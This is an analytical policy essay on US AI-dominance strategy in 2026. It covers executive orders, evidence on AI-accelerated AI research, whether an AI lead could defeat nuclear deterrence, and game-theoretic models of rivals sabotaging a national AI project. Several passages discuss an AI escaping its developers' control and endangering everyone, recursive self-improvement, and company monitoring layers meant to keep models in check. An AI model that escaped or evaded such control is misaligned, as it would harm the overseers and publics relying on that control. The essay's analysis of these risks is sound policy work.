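The next change followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos, a model that seemed able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. The Treasury Secretary and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting of Wall Street chief executives to warn them about it, as O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order*. Officials prepared an order on vetting such models, and several companies planned to send executives to the signing on 21 May. Trump cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

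The president signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, is mostly about defending computers. It required agencies to strengthen their networks within 30 days and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find software flaws and distribute fixes.

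It also gave the government its closest official contact so far with unreleased models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main codebreaking and cyber defence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a ruling while the model is still in development. The developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and one clause bars reading the section as authority for any compulsory licence or advance clearance.

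Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the government could use the discretion the order gave the NSA's director against companies it was fighting. He had Anthropic in mind, which was then in court with the administration over a Pentagon contract. That dispute between the government and a leading AI developer contrasts with the voluntary merger that Aschenbrenner predicted.

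The official wording stayed ambitious. The order refers to "our global AI dominance", and in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) the White House promises that the United States will continue "to dominate globally". Trump cited keeping a lead as his reason for cancelling the May signing.

A national security memorandum, also from June 2026, comes closer to seeking military dominance. Its purpose, according to the White House fact sheet, includes "technological overmatch against every adversary". Overmatch is a military term for an advantage so great that the enemy can't fight back effectively. The memorandum told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly, build high-security computing facilities that could run future AI at scale, and form a reserve of outside experts. It also offered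 to help companies protect their most advanced AI from foreign threats.

Parts of this memorandum resemble Gladstone's design, especially the secure buildings and the help with security. But agencies are to buy from several vendors, and the White House criticised the Biden memorandum that this one replaced for making them depend on a single supplier, as a national project would have done by design. The Pentagon had already agreed in May to put products from eight AI companies on its classified networks. Officials also had to make sure that no company could, without prior approval, switch off or alter an AI system that troops relied on. This gives the government control over the systems it uses but leaves the companies to decide what to build next.

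### "Super Intelligence" becomes the official name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It requires federal agencies, to the extent the law allows, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It does not launch a national project to build superintelligence.

The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* explains that the new term covers whatever federal law already defined as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, arguably including a spam filter. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition to Congress. Trump had introduced the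 name at the United Nations a week before the order, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on Truth Social, his social media platform, and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes preferred it to "superior intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

The change makes American intentions harder to read. Until that September, an official document about "superintelligence" would have been a warning sign that Washington was considering machines far beyond human ability. Now the term, written as two words, could refer to ordinary AI, such as a tax office chatbot. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a translator would have to add a note to distinguish the two meanings. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, told readers that the White House was using the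 term for AI in general, so Hendrycks evidently did not take the new name for a bid for superintelligence.

The accord in their title dates from the same day. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the four biggest builders of data centres, are not among the six. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and in use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. A board committee should receive reports from all three and make sure problems get fixed.

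The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The accord leaves oversight to each company's own directors, whereas Gladstone and Aschenbrenner both wanted the state to have the final say over superintelligence.

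On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as a task force to coordinate federal work and consult outsiders, including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. That role is again less warlike than the name and the choice of an intelligence chief suggest, and Trump did not give the force laboratories or computing power. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", by which he means being ahead in AI.

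### How far deeds have matched words

If "dominance" means a lead that no rival can contest, Washington's actions have fallen well short of it. A serious attempt would probably involve pooling the companies' chips, putting the strongest models under government command and spending public money on the scale of the companies' own budgets. Washington has neither ordered any of these steps nor claimed a strategic monopoly in its public documents, where the language of supremacy appears alongside clauses about broadband grants.

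The record looks more consistent if "dominance" means having the largest and most widely used AI industry. Washington has removed rules, attacked state laws, promoted exports and left companies alone to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is roughly what the administration said it would do. But an industry that large might produce superintelligence anyway, as Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of an intelligence recursion implies. The government would then have the means of dominance in the strict sense without having set up a project to get it.

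Public documents can't rule out a secret programme. The high-security computing facilities in the memorandum might one day be used to train models, not only to run them. But Gladstone's specialists thought that electricity use would reveal a full national project. If they were right, a hidden project would have to be much smaller than the ones advocates want.

Chinese leaders have responded in public mainly by presenting themselves as the cooperative party. A few days before the commission's November 2024 recommendation, Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Lima and, according to Lovely, called for more dialogue and treated AI as a global challenge comparable to climate change. In July 2025, three days after the American action plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation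 on it. He did not name the United States, but most listeners would probably have understood the reference. Kratsios argued roughly the opposite at the UN Security Council in September 2026, saying that governments should avoid new international structures that might constrain innovation.

Private opinion in China is harder to establish. The best account in Lovely's article is third-hand, from a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern on a podcast by Steve Hsu, whom Gwern describes as a long-time China hawk. Hsu met investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024 and found no interest in an AI arms race and no Chinese Manhattan Project. The people he met worried more about chips, Taiwan and the country's ageing population, and were confident that China could copy any important American achievement within a few years and make more money from it. Their views would be reassuring if they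 still held, but Hsu was reporting before Trump returned to office and before any of the orders on "dominance". The people he met also believed that China could catch up, whereas Kuiken predicts a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" for the loser.

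## How an AI lead could become decisive power

Kuiken warns about losing the race, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear a strategic monopoly. Both assume that the country with the best AI could turn its lead into power that rivals can't resist. For that to happen, a lead of a few months would have to grow much larger before rivals caught up. The better AI would have to produce better weapons, and the leader's armed forces would have to field them in time. To dictate terms to China or Russia, the leader would also have to defeat their nuclear deterrents.

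### What a recursion does to a six-month lead

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research, with a hypothetical developer whose AI does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human. The developer makes 10,000 copies, which together work as fast as a million researchers. Even if this sped up AI progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would take a year.

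Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and starts a recursion, while China continues at the ordinary pace. Six months later, China reaches the point where the United States started the recursion. If the recursion multiplies the speed of progress by *s*, the American lead is by then 6 × *s* months of ordinary progress.

| Overall speed-up | Gap after six months, in ordinary progress |
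|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 1.4 times | 8 months |
| 2 times | 1 year |
| 3 times | 18 months |
| 10 times | 5 years |

If China then starts an equally fast recursion, the gap stops growing and China stays six calendar months behind. With a tenfold speed-up, though, those six months contain five years of advances. The leader would briefly have a very large advantage, and would have to use it quickly or keep accelerating.

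The speed-up could be much smaller because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same chips, ten times as much labour would therefore produce about 3.5 times (10^0.55) as much software progress. Models also improve because companies train them on more chips, and faster research doesn't provide those chips. If software and training compute each accounted for half of progress, the overall speed-up would be (3.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 2.3, and the six-month lead would become 14 months.

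For a company with 1,000 researchers, the illustration's million AI copies would be a thousandfold increase in research labour. The same calculation gives an overall speed-up of about 23-fold, so the tenfold figure is not excessive by this measure. But the formula is least reliable at that scale, because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for a lack of experiments. The copies would also need chips to run on, and if they took half of those available for research, software progress would fall by about a quarter.

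Some bottlenecks may be absolute. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far when other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of a researcher's time, doing it instantly would at most double the output. Similarly, if a fifth of the time needed for each advance went on experiments that nobody could shorten, research could go at most five times as fast, and a six-month lead would grow to at most two and a half years.

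### How much AI is speeding up AI research now

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

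Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

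METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life". Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense had therefore not begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

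Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the researchers themselves must have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling overall progress without extra training compute requires software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

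Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but Anthropic had good reason to give its more productive researchers more chips for experiments. Counting those chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If that is right, a country with plenty of chips would gain more from AI researchers than one with few, and export controls would matter more.

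Anthropic's position has also shifted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In a securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

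Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more compute and investment. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He seems to have used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps scientists build its successors. Even on that reading, the two statements are not fully consistent, and the October one deserves more weight because it came with measurements.

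None of this yet points to a runaway American lead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) did not dispute that the United States and China were probably only months apart. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest public American ones, and the real gap may be wider because American laboratories have stronger models they have not released. For a recursion, the number of chips matters at least as much as the quality of today's models. The American advantage in chips is clearer, though sales of H200s to China would reduce it. If American laboratories progressed twice as fast, a six-month gap would become a year, or less if Chinese laboratories sped up too.

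### From better AI to superweapons

Hendrycks and colleagues use "superweapon" for an AI-enabled breakthrough that upsets the balance of power. A state seeking subnuclear dominance might use a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, or much better drones. A strategic monopoly would require something like a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, a way to locate every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops every missile.

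"Superintelligence Strategy" does not rest its case on any one of these routes to a monopoly. It argues that superintelligence would speed up all military invention, and that a country that alone possessed it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. It also allows for weapons that nobody has thought of. That possibility can't be ruled out, but it is equally hard to plan for, whereas the known routes can at least be examined.

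### Whether AI could defeat a secure second strike

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in 2025 that using AI to escape nuclear retaliation would be much harder than many AI specialists assume. They made the argument in Foreign Affairs and then in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A state could try to escape retaliation by destroying a rival's whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), cutting off the rival's leaders from their forces, or shooting down the missiles fired in response.

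Submarines are the hardest targets. A navy would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. Low-frequency sound travels well, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic disturbances and satellite images of wakes, with underwater drones filling in the gaps. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Chinese and Russian submarines also tend to stay near home, where an enemy would struggle to keep sensors in place. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be ruinous.

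Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that China and Russia use, look more vulnerable. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is well suited to searching them for trucks. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard by orders of magnitude. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and making the trucks drive faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

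These difficulties multiply because the attacker must find everything at once. Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine and a 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher. If the chances are independent, the attacker finds all of them with probability 0.95⁶ × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 44 per cent. In practice they would not be independent, since one breakthrough might expose the whole fleet or one successful deception might hide it, and the attacker could not find out by rehearsing which would happen.

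Missile defence has to work within about 30 minutes, against warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound among decoys that cost less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from tests that the enemy had strong reasons to falsify. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port, or Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

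Command networks are the most uncertain case, because AI is already good at hacking. An attacker who hacked them might delay retaliation long enough to hunt down the remaining weapons. However, some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and the networks have backups, some of which may not be digital. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Soviet engineers designed the Perimeter system to retaliate automatically if the leadership was dead.

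Other writers are less confident that deterrence would hold. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead could make a disarming first strike possible, and that such a strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours. Some strategists would also accept a strike that left the enemy with a few weapons, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. How much damage a leader would accept is a political question.

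The two camps even disagree about deception. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine", an AI that generates elaborate deceptions, among the threats to nuclear stability because it could disguise an attack. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research institute, uses the same phrase, but Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view as being that better deception would frustrate a first strike and so let deterrence hold. Geist has the better argument about hidden weapons, because the attacker has to see through every deception, while the defender needs only one or two to work.

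Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a very fast take-off, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. The outcome would then depend on whether the leader gains new capabilities faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean or rows of new interceptors, but they might not notice a program that could suddenly interpret satellite data the Americans already had. A software advance like this is the most plausible way for a short lead to become decisive, because it needs no new factories. But the president would still have to rely on a system that nobody had been able to test when launching hundreds of nuclear weapons.

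### Factories, testing and institutions

Most of the other superweapons have to be built. Suppose a missile defence takes two years to design and five to manufacture and install. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the total falls from seven years to 5.2. A rival six months behind would have plenty of time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that superintelligence would speed up fielding as well as invention. It might, by designing better factories and robots to work in them, but the first of those factories would still have to be built with existing machines. Cyberweapons are software, which a government can copy almost at once, so subnuclear dominance could come much sooner than a strategic monopoly.

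Institutions may be slower still, because armed forces have to test new equipment, rewrite doctrine and retrain people. Winter-Levy expects these delays to persist even after an overnight breakthrough. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They accept that AI is transformative and take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's twofold speed-up concerns tasks with checkable answers, whereas a plan to disarm a nuclear power is very hard to check in advance because the only full test is the attack itself.

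The argument from institutions is weaker if a government panics. The Manhattan Project went from theory to a working bomb in a few years, and an administration that feared losing everything might skip the usual tests. Even so, technical superiority does not guarantee that other countries will obey. Winter-Levy points to the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and to North Korea, which resists pressure from the United States and South Korea even though their combined economies are about a thousand times larger.

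### What follows if a lead is not decisive

If an AI lead brought no decisive power, the dominance strategy would lose most of its value. The United States would still want good AI for its economy and armed forces, but it could get that through ordinary competition, without a wartime programme. The main reason for MAIM would also disappear, because China would have little reason to risk a war over an American data centre that could not threaten its missiles. It could spend the money on decoys and quieter submarines instead.

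Even if an AI lead could not become decisive power, states would still have one motive for the sabotage that MAIM describes. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to sabotage a project that might lose control of its AI. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger China whether or not the Pentagon could have used it to win a war. Leaders in Beijing might also attack because they feared that an American lead would be decisive, even if they were wrong.

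The evidence better fits a middle case, at least for the next few years: a large lead might bring subnuclear dominance but not a strategic monopoly. That would be a great advantage in a war over Taiwan, so advocates of dominance would have a real goal, though one far short of world power. Rivals would have less reason to attack data centres and more reason to protect their arsenals. But Winter-Levy warns that a government that fears losing its second-strike capability may drive its launchers faster or let junior officers decide when to fire, and either would make an accidental nuclear launch more likely.

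## Why a visible bid gives rivals a reason to attack

Even if a rival feared an American AI project, attacking a nuclear power's laboratories would be very dangerous, and both sides would be better off with a deal that kept them safe. Anyone arguing against a national project has to explain why the two sides could not agree on one. Political scientists found an answer while studying ordinary wars.

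### Why an American promise would not be enough

War destroys things both sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Another is what he calls a commitment problem, in which both governments can see a good settlement, but one of them will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it.

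A rival may have a reason to attack when a state is about to become much stronger. That state would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but no court could enforce the promise. Once it is stronger, its rival will have to accept anything slightly better than losing a war. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon stresses that the rival attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This can happen even when each side knows that the other wants to avoid a war.

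Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder against the interests of Austria, Germany's ally, in the Balkans, and Russia could not have credibly promised restraint. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Fighting becomes rational when the shift from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In his simplest model the winner of a war takes everything, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of it, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the long run, the declining state fights when

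Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, they have equal chances of winning a war over it, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to each. If the rising state's chance of winning later rises to 90 per cent, a later war would be worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 to it, so it will insist on at least 72 in any settlement and leave its rival 28 at most. The rival therefore does better by fighting now. If war would destroy 30 per cent of the prize, fighting now is worth only 35 to the rival, while the later settlement leaves it 37, so it does not attack.

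The rising state may be unable to make up for its rival's future losses with concessions in advance. It can concede no more than everything the two states have to divide today, and if power shifts far and fast enough, one year of such concessions will not make up for decades of subordination.

A strategic monopoly would be close to the worst case in the theory. In the example, the later settlement leaves the rival something only because the rising state would still suffer losses in a war. A state that could disarm its rivals might lose almost nothing by fighting, and would then have no need to leave them anything. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of war before any state has built it. Hendrycks and Khoja make the point less formally, arguing that an American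 promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Aschenbrenner's coalition would offer other countries much the same promise.

States often keep bargains because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon points out that this doesn't work when the cheated party may be eliminated for good. The victim of a strategic monopoly would also have no later chance to punish cheating. Fearon sees one way out: the rising state can give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason. The equivalent for AI might be to share chips or access to the best models, but the American government would then be giving up the dominance it had set out to get.

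### Seeing the bid and guessing at it

The theory does not predict that every visible bid leads to war. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If rivals could see such an investment perfectly, they would attack before it took effect. Knowing this, the government would not invest, and peace would hold. War comes from uncertainty. A government that thinks it can hide its investment may try to complete it before rivals can react, and rivals who suspect this may strike without conclusive evidence.

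A visible bid therefore gives rivals a reason to attack, but if everyone understands this, the threat of attack also gives the leader a reason not to bid. MAIM depends on the leader deciding not to bid for that reason. But an AI project would be only partly visible, since rivals could judge its size from its data centres but not its purpose. On Debs and Monteiro's account, such uncertainty is dangerous.

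Private investment makes this harder. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* notes that economic growth can also shift power, but rarely both quickly and on a large scale. American AI companies may be an exception. They are building enormous computing power for commercial reasons, and threatening the US government can't deter a decision it didn't make. The government could at least call off a national project, and rivals would know what the project's computing power was for.

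In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Transparency would probably help, for the reasons Debs and Monteiro give, but Powell's condition suggests that speed would add to the danger, because a faster race would shift power more abruptly. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

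### A test for when a rival would attack

Powell's model treats war as a contest for the whole prize. A full nuclear exchange could do each side more harm than that prize is worth, so probably no shift in power would make one attractive. Sabotage has a more limited aim, which is to prevent the shift in power rather than to defeat the United States. Whether it makes sense depends on how much danger it removes and how much the attacker loses by it.

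Let *q* be the chance that the project gives its owner a monopoly that it can control, and *L* the loss to the rival if that happens. Let *r* be the chance that the owner loses control of the AI, and *M* the rival's loss in that case. Sabotage would remove a share *s* of the total risk, at a cost *C* that includes any retaliation. The rival attacks when

*s*(*qL* + *rM*) > *C*

As an illustration, suppose a rival would lose 100 under either a controlled monopoly, which has a 0.3 chance, or lost control, which has a 0.1 chance, and that sabotage would remove half the risk. The rival expects to lose 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 40 if it does nothing, and sabotage would reduce that by 20. It attacks if it expects to lose 10 by attacking, but not if it expects to lose 25.

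All of these quantities are the rival's estimates. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, emphasises that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state. An American president whose speeches persuade Congress that a project will succeed and be decisive therefore also raises Beijing's estimates of *q* and *L*.

Advocates of dominance have several replies to the argument, each meant to change one of the terms. The figures in the table are again invented, and the cost of attacking is 10 unless otherwise shown.

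| Reply | Term it changes | Saved by sabotage | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | Yes |
| Defences or speed would defeat sabotage | *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 8 | No |
| Secrecy would hide how close the project is | *q* seems to be 0.05, not 0.3 | 7.5 | No |
| Rivals would not dare | *C* rises from 10 to 25 | 20 | No |
| Rivals would not know when to strike | *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | 12 | Yes |
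| The United States can be trusted with a monopoly | *L* falls from 100 to 40 | 11 | Yes |
| The project would be safe | *r* falls from 0.1 to 0.02 | 16 | Yes |

The rival's decisions in the table depend on the invented numbers, but the differences between the replies do not. Trust in American intentions affects only *L*. Even if Chinese leaders thought an American monopoly would do them no harm, they would still face the risk of the Americans losing control of the AI, and sabotage would save them 5. Advocates also argue that China will race whatever the United States does. The test leaves this argument out because it concerns what Washington would gain by holding back, not what China would gain by attacking.

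The terms also change as a project advances. Early on, the project is easy to damage but may well fail anyway. Near the end it is likely to succeed, but there may be little left to sabotage. Suppose that early on *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.8, so sabotage is worth 12. In the middle it is worth 20, as before. By the end *q* has risen to 0.6 and *r* to 0.2, but *s* has fallen to 0.1, so sabotage is worth only 8. A rival facing a cost of 15 would attack only in the middle. The test leaves out the value of waiting for better information, and a cautious government that waits could miss its chance.

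*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divides the argument for MAIM into three claims: China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, China would use sabotage to prevent this, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The test covers the first two claims but not the third. Peter Wildeford accepts much of this reasoning, despite titling his piece *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He writes that if China believes superintelligence brings world domination, it would rather risk war than accept American domination. A critic can therefore accept that a bid gives China a reason to attack while doubting that the threat of attack will stop the bid.

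### Possible outcomes of an American project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues present the possible outcomes of an American project as a decision tree. Its branches depend on whether a rival sabotages the project, whether the project outpaces China, whether the Americans keep control of the intelligence recursion, and whether the recursion produces a superintelligence or a superweapon.

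In one scenario, the American project escapes sabotage, pulls ahead of China and stays under control, but never produces superintelligence or a superweapon. The United States gains very little because the balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing feels mortally threatened and condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

Several things have to go right for the project to succeed, even if nobody sabotages it. Suppose, using invented odds, that it has a 70 per cent chance of outpacing China, then an 80 per cent chance of staying under control, and then a 50 per cent chance of producing a decisive weapon.

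| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled monopoly | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 28% |
| In control, but nothing decisive | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 28% |
| Loss of control | 0.7 × 0.2 | 14% |
| Never outpaces China | 0.3 | 30% |

Each step looks fairly likely to succeed, but the project has only a 28 per cent chance of achieving its aim. The chances of monopoly and lost control are close to the 0.3 and 0.1 used in the attack test, so a rival would find sabotage attractive at a cost of 10. If sabotage halved the Americans' chance of success, it would fall to 14 per cent.

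The tree begins after the United States has decided to bid, so it cannot show whether bidding is better than holding back. An advocate of dominance would want a second tree in which the United States holds back, including branches where China makes its own bid. A project with a 28 per cent chance of success might still be the better choice if the alternatives were worse.

### The Manhattan Trap

Three months before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions that justify racing to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. They take those assumptions from advocates such as Aschenbrenner, without trying to prove them, and ask what else follows.

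One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden advance, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and the technology would have to defeat nuclear deterrents. The other assumption is that states are rational, care above all about survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. Otherwise, they would have no reason to race.

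An informed Beijing would see an American bid for AI dominance as a threat to its survival. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that China would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. They think it might gamble on a limited attack, using hackers, conventional weapons or even a tactical nuclear weapon, in the hope that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. They also cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though this is modest evidence because the players did not face the real consequences of war.

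The same assumptions make it more likely that the winner would lose control. A sudden advance leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and a race encourages states to spend less on that work. Losing control would also do more harm, because an AI that could overpower the Chinese armed forces would endanger everyone if it escaped. An advocate who argues that superintelligence would be fast and decisive therefore raises *L* and *M* in the attack test, and probably *r* as well. Katzke and Futerman add that even a project that stayed under control would give a few people decisive power over their own country, which could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

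LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, poses a similar dilemma. The winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back, whoever wins.

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would give any country a decisive advantage. He argues that it is unlikely to end any country's vulnerability to nuclear attack, so neither a crash programme nor a pre-emptive strike is warranted. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Even then, racing for such powers would not make much sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

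If Fearon is right, *L* is much smaller than Katzke and Futerman assume. Their argument also does not rule out a more modest policy, since they accept that a government could pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. It most weakens the case of advocates who justify a national project by saying the winner will dominate everyone else.

### Whether both sides would rather hold back

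Advocates of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma instead. They give each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is then worthwhile only for a state that expects the other to race. If *p* is the chance that the other state will hold back, restraint is better when

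10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

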